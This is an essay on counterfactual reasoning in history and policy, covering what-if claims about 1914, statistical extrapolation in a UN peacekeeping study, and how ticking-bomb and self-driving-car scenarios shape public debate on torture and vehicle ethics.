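Blaise Pascal remarked that history would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter. Fearon asks whether this makes a gene for nose length a cause of the First World War. He suggests two ways to say no. We could reserve the word "cause" for things that regularly produce the effect, or we could ask how far something made this outcome more likely than the alternatives. Cleopatra's nose left a war in 1914 about as improbable as countless other futures, whereas a widespread belief in attacking first made it much more likely.

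Ranking causes takes more than one imagined case. To show that the belief in attacking first mattered more than the murder, we would have to imagine one 1914 with the belief but no murder and another with the murder but no belief, then argue that war was more likely in the first.

### Historians for and against

Many historians reject what-if claims. A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, wrote that "a historian should never deal in speculations about what did not happen". In *What Is History?* (1961), E. H. Carr called such speculation a parlour game and noted that people speculate about events they regret, such as the Russian Revolution, but hardly ever about the Norman Conquest.

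Carr also thought accidents teach us little. In his example, a man called Robinson crosses the road to buy cigarettes, and a drunk driver with bad brakes kills him at a blind corner. Robinson would have lived if he had not smoked. But Carr thought only the drink, the brakes and the corner are worth calling causes, because knowing about them helps us prevent other deaths.

Richard Evans renewed the criticism of what-if history in *Altered Pasts*, a book based on his 2013 lectures. He objects less to short-range what-ifs than to long ones, in which every step adds more things that could have gone differently. The arithmetic supports him. If each step in a story is 90 per cent likely given the one before, a three-step story has a 73 per cent chance of being right, and a twenty-step story has a 12 per cent chance. Evans also finds a lot of wishful thinking, especially in stories where Britain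 stays out of the war in 1914 and keeps its power.

Niall Ferguson defended what-ifs in *Virtual History* (1997), arguing that people in the past faced several possible futures and that we misunderstand their decisions if we consider only the one that came about. Under his strict rule, historians should consider only alternatives that surviving documents show people considered at the time. British neutrality in 1914 meets this rule because the cabinet argued about it for days. But the rule excludes accidents, such as Princip missing Archduke Franz Ferdinand, because people don't debate them beforehand.

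Richard Ned Lebow, an American political scientist, objects that this rule is too narrow. He argues that ordinary history and what-ifs differ only in degree, since both combine evidence with general assumptions about how people behave. He separates plausible what-ifs, which could have come about through small, realistic changes, from "miracle" ones, such as Napoleon having a radio at Waterloo. A miracle what-if may still help us think about how much a factor mattered, but it doesn't show that history could have gone that way.

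Carr and Evans are right about the temptation. The political scientist Jack Levy points out that leaders defend their policies by describing the disasters that other choices would have caused. But Evans's warning about long stories is a better guide than Taylor's ban, because a historian who follows the ban has to either stop explaining why things happened or rely on what-ifs without stating or defending them.

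### Which other facts to keep

In 1947 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman described a problem that affects every what-if claim. Take the claim that a certain match would have lit if someone had struck it. To support it, we rely on a law about matches and on some facts, such as that the match was dry and that there was oxygen in the room. But another fact is that the match did not light. If we keep this fact and the oxygen but drop the assumption that the match was dry, the same law implies that the match would have been wet if someone had struck it.

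This is absurd, even though every fact we kept was true. Goodman answered that we may keep only facts that are "cotenable" with the supposition, meaning they would still have been true if the supposition had been true. The match's dryness qualifies, because striking a match doesn't make it wet. Goodman saw that this answer is circular, since it uses one counterfactual to explain another. The closest-situation rule avoids this circularity, but we still have to judge which situations are closest.

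Historians can still use cotenability, despite its circularity, to consider what else would have been different. Fearon's example is a dispute about the "cult of the offensive", the belief among European leaders before 1914 that attacking first brought huge advantages. Stephen Van Evera argued that without this belief each country could have waited longer before mobilising its army, and that the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would probably have stayed small.

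Scott Sagan replied that the great powers planned to attack partly because they needed offensives to protect their allies. With purely defensive armies, Russia might have lost France to Germany, or Germany might have lost Austria-Hungary to Russia, and smaller wars might have followed. In Goodman's terms, the absence of the cult of the offensive is not cotenable with an otherwise unchanged 1914.

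Fearon accepts this kind of objection but rejects the objection that the imagined event could not have happened. The philosopher Jon Elster had argued that we can't sensibly ask how the American economy would have grown without railways. We would need to know whether someone would have invented the petrol engine sooner, and a theory good enough to tell us that would probably also show that the railways were inevitable. Fearon answers that something inevitable can still have effects, so a critic has to show that removing the railways would have changed something else that mattered to growth.

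The usual advice is therefore to change as little as possible. Fearon expects this to work better for single decisions than for large causes such as nationalism, because leaders often considered several options and we can imagine them choosing another without changing much else. But Lebow, quoted by King and Zeng, wrote that "'Surgical' counterfactuals are no more realistic than surgical air strikes," since even a small change can have side effects.

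A small change may also delay an outcome without preventing it. In 1964 Brazil's president, João Goulart, was lenient with naval mutineers, which turned senior officers against him, and the army overthrew him. Alfred Stepan argued that other choices might have saved Brazilian democracy. Fearon objects that if no civilian could have governed Brazil for long in the political deadlock of the time, a firmer president might only have faced a later coup.

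### Six criteria and the archduke

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, two political scientists, proposed six criteria for judging what-ifs in 1996:

1. Clarity: say exactly what you are changing and what you think would have followed.
2. Logical consistency: the assumptions that link the change to the outcome must fit with each other and with the change. This is Goodman's cotenability.
3. Historical consistency: alter as few well-established facts as possible.
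4. Theoretical consistency: the linking assumptions should fit well-supported theories.
5. Statistical consistency: they should fit well-supported statistical patterns.
6. Projectability: they should have other consequences that we can check in the real world.

The archduke's survival is a good case to try them on. On the morning of 28 June 1914, a conspirator threw a bomb at his car. It missed him but injured several people. After a reception at the town hall, the archduke set off to visit a wounded officer. Nobody had told his driver about the new route, so the driver took a wrong turning and stopped to reverse close to Princip, who shot the archduke and his wife.

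A clear version of the claim is that if someone had told the driver the route and the archduke had left Sarajevo alive, the great powers would not have gone to war in 1914. "There would have been no First World War" is a much bolder claim, because it also covers every later year. The scenario easily satisfies historical consistency, because one sentence to the driver would have been enough to save the archduke.

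Logical consistency is harder to establish. People usually give two reasons for expecting peace if the archduke had survived. The first, that he opposed a war with Serbia and would have continued to oppose it, fits the supposition. The second, that Austria-Hungary would have had no excuse to attack, is harder to reconcile with it, because the bomb still explodes in this version of events. The police had already arrested the man who threw it and would still have had a chance to trace the weapons to Serbia. We would have to either make a larger change to remove the bomb or argue that a failed murder would have led to nothing worse than angry demands.

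Theoretical consistency mainly affects the bolder claim. According to theories of preventive war, a state may attack because it expects a rival to overtake it, and German generals feared that Russia would be too strong for them by about 1917. Their fear didn't make war in 1914 inevitable, but anyone who predicts a long peace has to explain why Germany would not have gone to war before Russia became too strong. Lebow responds that the murder was more than an excuse for a war that was coming anyway, and that the danger might have passed if peace had lasted a few more years.

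As for statistical consistency, the great powers had already come through crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, Bosnia in 1908, and the Balkans in 1912 and 1913 without a general war. If a new crisis came every two years and each had a one in five chance of ending in a general war (both figures are invented), the chance of war in the second half of 1914 would be about 5 per cent. The chance of getting through ten years and five crises without a general war would be only 33 per cent.

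To test a what-if claim for projectability, we check its other implications against the archives. If the archduke restrained others, the records of earlier crises should show it, and they do. In 1913 he opposed the chief of staff's calls to attack Serbia. If Austria-Hungary would not have decided on war without the murder, its plans from just before the murder should be milder. This fits a foreign ministry memorandum from late June 1914, which recommended diplomatic pressure.

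So the claim about 1914 meets the criteria fairly well, as long as we account for the bomb, but the claim that the war would never have happened is little better than a guess. The criteria still leave plenty of room for dispute, because historians disagree about which theories are well supported. Tetlock reported in 1999 that experts on world politics were more willing to accept what-ifs that fit their own theories.

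### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to calculate a counterfactual when we know enough to write down equations. We infer the background conditions from what actually happened, make the imagined change, and calculate the consequences.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that towns on a river build one metre of flood wall for every bad flood in the past century. When a new flood comes, the damage in millions of pounds is:

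damage = 20 + 2 × past floods − 4 × height of wall + local factors

Local factors are everything else about the town, such as blocked drains. One town has had three bad floods, has a three-metre wall, and suffers £17 million of damage. What would the damage have been with a four-metre wall?

1. Infer the background. Without local factors, the damage would be 20 + 6 − 12 = 14. It was 17, so this town's local factors are worth 3.
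2. Make the change. Set the wall to four metres, and suspend the rule that ties walls to past floods. The town has still had three floods.
3. Work out the consequences. The damage is 20 + 6 − 16 + 3 = 13, so the extra metre would have saved £4 million.

If we skip the first step, we get £10 million, which ignores what the flood revealed about this town's drains. If we forget to suspend the rule in the second step, we reason backwards from the wall to the weather. Towns with four-metre walls have had four floods, so we assume this one has too and get £15 million.

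The second step also answers Goodman's question for anyone who accepts the equations. We keep whatever the change doesn't affect and recalculate the rest. Striking a match affects whether it lights but not whether it was dry, so we can keep the fact that it was dry but not the fact that it didn't light.

We can't describe the Austro-Hungarian government with equations, but the order of the steps is still useful. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary in July 1914, after the archduke's murder, so we can't assume it would have made the same promise if he had lived. But the promise is evidence of what German leaders were already willing to do, so it belongs in the first step.

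### Inside and outside the data

Policy researchers usually get their equations from data, and more than one equation may fit the same data. Suppose y is 1 when x is 1, 2 when x is 2, and 3 when x is 3. The formula y = x fits these observations exactly, but so does y = x + 0.1(x−1)(x−2)(x−3), because the added term is zero at all three points.

| x | y = x | y = x + 0.1(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) |
|---|---|---|
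| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2.50 | about 2.46 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 60.4 |

At 2.5, which lies between the observations, it hardly matters which formula we use. At 10, one formula's answer is six times the other's, and we can't find out which is right by studying the three observations further, so our answer depends on the formula we assumed.

Mark Twain mocked long-range extrapolation in an 1883 passage quoted in King and Zeng's *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009). The lower Mississippi had been getting shorter by more than a mile a year, so Twain reasoned that a million years earlier it must have been over 1.3 million miles long and "stuck out over the Gulf of Mexico like a fishing rod".

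Real what-ifs that go beyond the data are harder to spot, because researchers use many variables at once. The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng proposed a test in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006). With one variable, a what-if is inside the data if it lies between the smallest and largest observed values. With two, each observation is like a nail in a cork board, and a what-if is inside the data if it lies within a rubber band stretched around all the nails. Mathematicians call this region the convex hull, and it can have any number of dimensions.

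A combination of features can fall outside the data even when each feature is common in the data. If every democracy in the data is rich and every autocracy is poor, a rich autocracy falls outside the data, even though they include many rich countries and many autocracies.

King and Zeng also proved that the possible disagreement between two formulas grows with distance from a point in the data where they agree. If the formulas never get steeper than L₁ and L₂ respectively, their answers at a distance d from that point can differ by at most (L₁ + L₂) × d. The formulas may still agree far away, but the data can't guarantee that they will.

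King and Zeng tried the test on data that researchers use to study the effects of democracy. The what-ifs of Poland becoming an autocracy in 1990 and Hungary becoming a full democracy in 1989 were inside the data. An autocratic Canada in 1996 and a fully democratic Saudi Arabia were outside, because the data contained nothing similar enough. King and Zeng then switched every full democracy to autocracy and every autocracy to full democracy, one country and one year at a time. Only 28.4 per cent of the 5,814 resulting what-ifs were inside the data. Studies that estimate a single effect of democracy from all such countries also rely on the other 71.6 per cent.

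A what-if can fall within the outer boundary of the data but still be far from any actual observation, so a second check counts how many observations are close to it. About a quarter of the observations were close to the imagined democratic Hungary, and almost none were close to the imagined democratic Saudi Arabia. Neither check requires researchers to choose a formula or specify which effect of democracy they want to study.

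### Peacekeepers and short wars

In 2000 Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis published an influential study of 124 civil wars since the Second World War, examining whether United Nations operations help to build a lasting peace. They offered their results as guidance for policy. Seven of the wars had "multidimensional" operations, which go beyond keeping the peace to tasks such as running elections and rebuilding the economy. According to their formula, such an operation multiplied the odds of success by 23.

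King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, took each war in turn and asked what would have happened if the UN had made the opposite choice about whether to send an operation. Every one of these what-ifs was outside the data, and on average only 1.3 per cent of the observations were close to each one. One reason is that the parties had signed a peace treaty in all the wars with a UN operation, but in only about a fifth of the others.

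To show the consequences, they added one term to the formula, which let the effect of a peacekeeping operation depend on how long the war had lasted. The new formula fitted the actual wars about equally well, and its predictions were nearly the same as the original's for all but six of them. But the two formulas' predictions for the what-if cases were almost unrelated. Under the original formula, an operation raises the chance of success most after short wars. Under the new one, it makes hardly any difference after them. The coefficients imply that an operation multiplies the odds of success by about 1.6 after a war of five months, and that the multiplier reaches 23 only after a war of six and a half years. An official deciding where to send peacekeepers first would therefore put the shortest wars at the top of the list under the original formula and at the bottom under the new one.

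King and Zeng argued that the data could not support either piece of advice. They did not claim that the new formula was better or show that the operations fail.

Doyle and Sambanis replied in *No Easy Choices* (2007). They agreed that nobody should extrapolate too far from the data, but argued that their original formula fitted better and had never been their only evidence. King and Zeng answered in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* that Doyle and Sambanis had reported the one measure of fit, out of fourteen, that favoured them most. They added that none of the other four types of UN operation in the 2000 study had shown a clear benefit, and that the case for UN operations therefore did depend on this formula.

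Other critics questioned the test itself. Philip Schrodt objected that a point just outside the band can be closer to the data than a point in a gap inside it, a problem the second check is meant to address. James Morrow argued that we can use a good theory to reason about cases far from the data. A college friend of his used relativity to work out what the world would look like if light travelled at 30 miles an hour, although no one had observed anything close to those conditions. King and Zeng accept this, but they doubt that many political theories are precise enough to determine which formula to use.

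The most serious criticism is that the test is too strict. Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides argued in 2008 that when a study has many variables, almost any what-if will fail. They preferred to ask whether the what-if lies within the range of the population the data came from. King and Zeng replied that we rarely know that range. If the observations are 0, 1 and 3, and we assume a population that could produce any whole number, a what-if at 200 would count as safe. They also said the difficulty with many variables is real. To have data near every combination of ten variables, each with ten levels, we would need at least ten billion observations.

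The peacekeeping study shows that both sides have a point. A war without a peacekeeping operation could pass the test only if its other characteristics were a blend of those of the seven wars with one. The formula had ten other variables, and seven points can't enclose a region in ten dimensions, just as two nails can't hold a rubber band around an area. Almost all the wars without an operation were therefore bound to fail, however ordinary they were. So failing the test doesn't tell us much about whether a what-if is far-fetched, though it is a good sign that seven operations are too few for judging what an eighth would have done in a different kind of war.

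When a what-if fails, King and Zeng suggest reporting how much the answer depends on the formula, collecting data closer to the question, finding a theory that settles the choice of formula, testing the theory's other predictions, or asking a question the data can answer. For the peacekeepers, a better question might be whether these operations helped in wars that ended with a signed treaty. Roughly two dozen such wars had no operation and could serve as a comparison, though they might still differ in other ways from the seven that had one.

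## How unrealistic scenarios distort public debate

Thought experiments reach most people through speeches, interviews and television drama, where nobody lists the stipulations or explains what the case is for. An audience can understand a scenario, judge it soundly, and still come away with a false picture of the real problem. The author may have treated as certain something no official could know, or offered two options when in reality there are several. The story usually covers a few minutes, so it leaves out the institutions that would carry out the decision and most of what happens afterwards. Repetition makes this worse, because people who often hear about a rare case may start to think it is normal.

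### The ticking bomb

The philosopher Henry Shue gave an early version of the best-known example in 1978. In the passage that Allhoff quotes in *Why Talk about Ticking Time-Bombs?*, a fanatic has hidden a nuclear device in the heart of Paris. There is no time to evacuate, and the only hope is to torture him, find the device and deactivate it. Shue opposed torture but said he could not deny that it was permissible in a case exactly like this. He also warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics".

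McMahan points out in *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy* that an older version of the case, which Michael Walzer wrote in 1973, involved a captured rebel leader who "knows or probably knows" where his side has hidden some bombs in apartment buildings. Later writers turned the bombs into a nuclear weapon and the rebel into a terrorist, and dropped the word "probably".

The ticking-bomb case became famous after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The American lawyer Alan Dershowitz asked his audiences who would support non-lethal torture in such a case, and reported, "Virtually every hand is raised." Luban (2005), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, compares this with a poll from November 2001 in which 32 per cent of Americans favoured torturing terror suspects. Dershowitz's audiences were not a random sample, but he had also asked a different question from the poll's. According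 to the Prindle Institute (2022), senior British politicians, including Theresa May and Boris Johnson, used ticking-bomb cases in evidence to a parliamentary committee to defend the possibility of authorising torture or other cruel treatment.

Officials have used the same kind of story in other debates. Gelman (2006) recalls that when the American government wanted access to encryption keys, officials kept asking what would happen if someone kidnapped a little girl and the police could not read the messages that might save her.

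For torture to save the city in Shue's story, at least six things must be true:

1. There is a bomb, and it will go off soon.
2. The prisoner knows where it is.
3. Torture will make him talk before it explodes.
4. What he says will be true, and precise enough to act on.
5. The police can then reach the bomb and disarm it.
6. Nothing less terrible would have worked.

An essay in the *UCLA Law Review* gives a similar list and adds what it calls the most important condition, that torture will stay confined to such rare cases.

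Real interrogators know much less than those in the ticking-bomb scenario. In 1995 the Philippine police tortured a Pakistani bomb-maker and so prevented an al-Qaeda plot to blow up eleven airliners and assassinate the Pope, a case people often cite as a real ticking bomb. Luban notes that the police did not know about any specific al-Qaeda plot when they began, and that they tortured the man for weeks, to the point that they were surprised he was still alive. They would have done the same to him if there had been no plot, so a success that nobody could have foreseen cannot justify their decision to begin.

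### How the conditions compound

Each condition may look reasonable separately, but they compound like the steps of a long what-if about history. If each is 70 per cent likely given the ones before it (an invented figure), the chance that all six are true is about 12 per cent. Even for someone much more confident about each condition, the total falls quickly:

| Chance of each condition, given the ones before | Chance that all six hold |
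|---|---|
| 50% | about 2% |
| 70% | about 12% |
| 90% | about 53% |
| 95% | about 74% |

If each condition had a 70 per cent chance of holding, an official who ordered torture in a hundred such emergencies would need it and succeed with it in about twelve. In 51, at least one of the first two conditions would fail, so the person tortured would have nothing to tell.

These figures will not persuade someone who only counts lives, because a 12 per cent chance of saving a thousand people still saves 120 on average. Luban asks what else this reasoning would allow. A 1 per cent chance of saving a thousand people saves ten on average, so may we torture nine people for it? He also asks whether we may torture all fifty captives if one of them might know where a terrorist leader is hiding, and whether we may torture a man's child in front of him if he has the information and won't talk. Luban objects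 that people who raised their hands for hurting one guilty man to save a city have accepted a method of calculation that would also justify hurting the innocent.

In *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"*, Scheppele argues that once we admit some number of lives would justify torture, the debate shifts from whether to torture to how much must be at stake, and in a war on terrorism the stakes always seem enormous. Luban compares winning that concession to persuading a vegetarian to eat one oyster because it has no nervous system.

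### From one decision to an institution

In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), Shue distinguished two ways in which ticking-bomb stories depart from reality. They idealise by adding helpful features, such as the right prisoner and a prompt, accurate confession. They also abstract by removing unhelpful features, above all the organisation that torture requires. Making a fanatic tell the truth within an hour without killing him takes training and practice. A state that wants to be ready for even one bomb must therefore employ torturers and have them practise torture before there is a bomb.

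Luban asks who would teach torture techniques, whether doctors would specialise in keeping prisoners alive, and whether companies would compete to sell the equipment. In the story, the person who agonises over the decision seems to be the one who carries it out. In a real organisation, a senior official decides what counts as an emergency, and an interrogator far below learns only that the rules have changed. At Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, military intelligence officers told guards to make sure that a prisoner "has a bad night", and left them to work out what that meant.

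The record of supposed emergency measures is bad. Israeli interrogators were using what Luban calls "torture lite" on two-thirds of their Palestinian captives when the country's Supreme Court intervened in 1999. In Argentina in the 1970s, members of terrorist cells fled whenever one of them had been missing for 48 hours, so interrogators faced a real deadline. Many interrogators had qualms at first, but by the end young officers were betting on who could kidnap the prettiest girl to rape and torture.

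Dershowitz proposed requiring a warrant from a judge, because he thought that officials would torture in an emergency anyway and that a warrant would at least make them accountable. The history of Israel and Argentina shows that interrogators can stretch an exception for emergencies until it covers most of their prisoners. Neither country had a warrant system like the one he proposed, so this history does not refute him, but a judge who hears only from the police would have trouble telling real emergencies from false ones. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron also argues that a law permitting torture would corrupt the rest of the law.

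The ticking bomb case is a poor guide to policy even if everyone's verdict on it is right. A policy applies for many years to every prisoner whom officials suspect, while the verdict concerns one prisoner about whom we know everything that matters.

### What the ticking bomb does refute

McMahan agrees that the law should ban torture without exception, but he denies that torture is always morally wrong. He thinks the ticking bomb case is a legitimate counterexample to that claim. Because the claim covers every possible case, it does not matter that this one is improbable.

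McMahan also thinks that the huge number of potential victims gives people the wrong idea of why the torture would be permissible. In his own version, the prisoner has ordered his followers to torture one innocent person in a secret place, and only torturing the prisoner will reveal where. One person is tortured either way, yet McMahan still thinks we may torture the prisoner. He argues that because the prisoner is to blame for somebody having to suffer, it is fairer for him to suffer than the innocent person.

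Another of McMahan's cases involves no interrogation. An agent of a brutal regime is on a small island, torturing a captured rebel with a device that causes agony but no injury. The rebel's friends are on the shore and need an hour to get a boat. They have rifles and an identical device. McMahan argues that if they may shoot the agent to stop him, they may instead disable him with an hour of pain, since that is better for him than death. Someone who accepts killing in defence of others but calls torture absolutely wrong has to explain why the friends must shoot him. One could answer that the friends only stop the agent from acting, whereas an interrogator breaks a prisoner's will and makes him betray his own side. McMahan doubts that this difference could support an absolute ban on interrogational torture but not on defensive torture.

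Critics often object that we can never be certain the prisoner is guilty. McMahan replies that the same is true of a person we shoot in self-defence, and that the difference is only one of degree. He is right, but the difference is very large, because a man running at us with an axe gives us good evidence of what he intends, whereas a man tied to a chair may not know anything.

Luban has another reason for refusing to debate the ticking bomb case, which is that turning torture into a puzzle makes people more willing to consider it. In *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb* (2008), he considers four readings of Shue's remark about artificial cases and prefers the one on which some acts ought to remain unthinkable. McMahan thinks this tactic fails because the case convinces most people that torture could be justified in it, so opponents of torture who won't admit this look naive. They would do better,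 he thinks, to grant the point and explain why it has so little to do with the law. He adds that a soldier or police officer might one day face such a choice and need moral guidance.

A similar case happened in Frankfurt in 2002. Police had arrested a law student who had kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy and collected the ransom, and they believed the boy was still alive. The deputy police chief, Wolfgang Daschner, ordered an officer to threaten the student with severe pain. The student told the truth within minutes, but he had killed the boy days earlier, so the first condition was not met, though the police hadn't known that. A German court convicted Daschner but gave him only a warning with a suspended fine, which is roughly what McMahan recommends for officials who break the ban with a good reason. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the threat had been inhuman treatment.

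Allhoff draws a stronger conclusion from the ticking bomb case than McMahan does. In an earlier defence of torture, Allhoff argues that the case counts against Kantianism, the view that some duties hold whatever the consequences, and that eliminating such theories "paves the way" for justifying torture in the real world. The case is a fair objection to Kantianism, but eliminating such theories does little to justify real-world torture. The remaining theories permit torture only if certain facts are true, and the ticking bomb case gives us no evidence about those facts.

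### What people approve of when they approve

In 2014, Joseph Spino and Denise Cummins tested the hidden assumptions of the ticking bomb scenario by asking hundreds of people online about variations of it. According to Jarrett's (2014) summary for the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, support for torture fell when people read that it was unlikely to work or that other methods of interrogation were available. Support rose when they read that the suspect was a terrorist or had planted the bomb.

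Spino and Cummins concluded that people who supported torturing a guilty suspect were partly endorsing a punishment, since their greater support was not explained by a belief that he was more likely to have the information. *The fine line between interrogation and retribution* (Sood and Carlsmith, 2009) had reported much the same in a national sample of Americans. Their wish to interrogate a suspect harshly closely followed their wish to punish him, and depended on how bad a person he seemed rather than on how likely the interrogation was to work.

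This is awkward for defenders of torture who present the ticking bomb as a regrettable choice between harms. McMahan could say that people are rightly responding to the prisoner's responsibility for the threat. But then their judgment depends largely on the stipulation that the prisoner is guilty, which real interrogators often cannot establish.

Surveys by Hassner, in *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* (2022), suggest that the most misleading stipulation may be an unnoticed one, that the interrogation will be quick. About a thousand Americans read that the CIA had a suspect with information about a coming attack, and that he was more likely to cooperate if interrogators kept him awake. Of those who read only this, 76 per cent approved of keeping him awake. Approval was 74 per cent among those who also read that he probably wouldn't reveal anything new but could help to confirm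 suspicions. It was 60 per cent among those who read that the interrogation might last a month.

In a second survey, everyone answered the basic question first, and those who had approved then learned about the month. Approval fell from 76 to 46 per cent. When asked why they had changed their minds, 61 per cent chose the answer that a month was too long to deprive someone of sleep, and only 34 per cent chose the answer that the information would come too late or be out of date. In the first survey, 87 per cent of those who named a time expected waterboarding to produce useful information in less than a week.

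The two studies seem to disagree about whether people care if torture works. But Spino and Cummins told people it was likely to fail, while Hassner told them it would produce something of modest value, which is a reason to go ahead if you think anything might help. Hassner concludes that opponents should talk about cruelty rather than effectiveness. That advice may not apply to harsher methods, because the interrogations people judged involved only sleep deprivation, which many may not regard as torture until they hear how long it lasts. The finding about time is more solid. A clock in the story implies that the suffering will be short, and many people who approve of an hour would not approve of a month.

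### Whom should a self-driving car hit?

The 70,000 people who judged the three trolley cases did so on Moral Machine, a website mainly about self-driving cars. In the car scenarios, the brakes have failed, and the car will kill one group if it goes straight on and another if it swerves. The groups differed at random in features such as number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Sometimes one group consisted of pets. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories.

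The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Preferences varied by region, and the preference for the young was weaker in many Asian countries. The researchers thought that governments ought to know when their rules would be unpopular, but they did not say that engineers should obey the majority. In 2017 a German government commission had already said that cars must not choose victims by age, sex or other personal features.

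The website offered only two options, and Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that this left out the answer many people would prefer. When they let people say that the car should treat both sides equally, most chose that answer for differences in features such as age, sex and social status. The two-option format had made people seem to want cars that discriminate on these features.

If users had been indifferent to age and clicked at random, the young and the old would have survived equally often, so forcing people to choose did not create the preference. But a person who thinks a car should ignore age may still click on the child when an answer is required, and that click looks the same as one from somebody who firmly believes that old people matter less. The 49 points measure how people break a tie, which is a poor basis for deciding whether the car should consider age at all.

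The scenario also assumes information that a real car would not have. Some of the characters are doctors, executives, criminals or homeless people, which sensors cannot detect. Deaths are certain whichever way the car goes. Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that the scenario also requires an unusual combination, in which the car has enough control to determine who is hit but not enough to avoid hitting anyone. He thought we should instead discuss ordinary situations, such as how a car should approach a crossing when its view of the pavement is unclear. Britain's Highway Code gives a braking distance of about 14 metres from 30 miles an hour and about 6 metres from 20. Slowing down near a parked van will prevent many of the collisions in which a choice of victim could arise, but it also makes every journey a little longer, and millions of cars will face that trade-off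 every day.

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. American investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. The crash did not involve a choice between victims, and a debate about whether to hit one person or five would not have revealed any of these faults.

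Geoff Keeling defended the trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He accepted that real collisions involve risk and poor information. In his view, the simple cases help us find out which considerations matter morally, and applying those considerations to real collisions takes further work. The need for that work is not an objection to using simple cases to identify the considerations.

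Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who had worked on Moral Machine, pointed out in 2019 that a car shifts risk between people even when nobody is about to die. When a car passes between a cyclist and an oncoming lorry, moving away from the cyclist brings it closer to the lorry. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a billion such manoeuvres the usual position kills ten cyclists and two passengers, while a position slightly nearer the lorry kills six cyclists and four passengers. Moving over would save two lives overall, but two more passengers would die. Whoever sets the distance is therefore making the same kind of trade-off as in a trolley case, across a billion manoeuvres and without picking any particular victim.

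This is a good reply to the claim that trolley cases have nothing to do with cars. It does not justify the website's questions about executives and homeless people, because the distance from the lorry has to be set without knowing who is on the bicycle.

By 2026 much of the academic work had shifted to how a vehicle should distribute risk in ordinary traffic. In 2023, for example, Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues published a method for planning a car's path that weighs the total risk, how equally it is shared and the position of the worst-off person. Legislators have largely avoided deciding whom a vehicle should spare. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires the system to put human life first and forbids it to weigh lives by personal characteristics. Britain's 2024 act sets a general standard that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human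 drivers. Philosophers still disagree about how much trolley cases can contribute, but they now mainly dispute how to reason from a simple case to a choice between risks.

### Why detail persuades

Adding a condition to a story cannot make it more likely, but Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often think it does. In their most famous example, Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second, which cannot be more probable because all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers.

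Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a conference in 1982, one group of experts put the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983 at 0.14 per cent on average. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended, and gave an average of 0.47 per cent. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story easier to imagine and therefore more convincing, although relations could also have broken down in many other ways.

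Critics have said that some people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer about Linda sensible. That does not explain the forecasters' answers, since each forecaster saw only one version. The wording of the question does matter, however. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of people gave a higher figure for the second. When they asked how many of the 100 men in the survey fitted each description, only 25 per cent gave a higher figure for the second. Readers can ask the same kind of question about a political scenario, such as how many of the last hundred people whom the police held on suspicion of terrorism knew the location of a bomb that was about to explode.

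Details such as a hidden device, a smiling fanatic and a clock make a ticking-bomb story more gripping. They do no harm if the story is only a counterexample to a moral principle, because a counterexample doesn't have to be likely. But they can mislead listeners who treat the story as a forecast of what interrogators will face.

Many people in a public debate will already have seen the scenario on television. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, warned in 2007 against what he called generalising from fictional evidence. His example was people who begin a discussion of AI by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They start from the film and adjust from there, as if its events had once occurred, though few would say that a film proves anything. A scriptwriter chose those events because they make a good film, so they provide no information about real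 machines.

The American drama *24*, in which an agent repeatedly tortures suspects to prevent attacks, raised the practical question of whether such scenes affect public support for torture. Kearns and Young (2017), in *If Torture is Wrong, What About 24?*, showed 150 people scenes in which torture worked, scenes in which it failed, or an interrogation without torture. Those who saw it work became more supportive of it. Kearns and Young also report that those who saw it fail did not become less supportive, but with only about fifty people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest drop. If the result is right, regularly watching both kinds of scene would still increase support for torture.

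A post on the blog Thing of Things suggests that people who hear the ticking-bomb question may be describing what the hero of an action film would do. The post recommends treating factual questions separately, such as how often suspects tell the truth under torture and how often the police hold the right person in time, because imagining a case can't answer them.

### When a simple case improves the argument

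Real cases can distort a debate too. Albie Sachs, a South African lawyer whom the apartheid regime's security police had tortured with sleep deprivation, told a conference that it would be horrific to discuss torture by imagining situations. His account of collapsing on the floor while men prised his eyes open is very moving. McMahan asks how we would respond if the same words came from a jailer whom rescuers had kept awake to find the keys to cells where his colleagues were torturing prisoners. Many readers will feel less sympathy. This shows, as Sachs's story alone could not, that our reaction to the story depends on his innocence and his captors' cause as well as on what they did to him. It doesn't show that the rescuers acted rightly.

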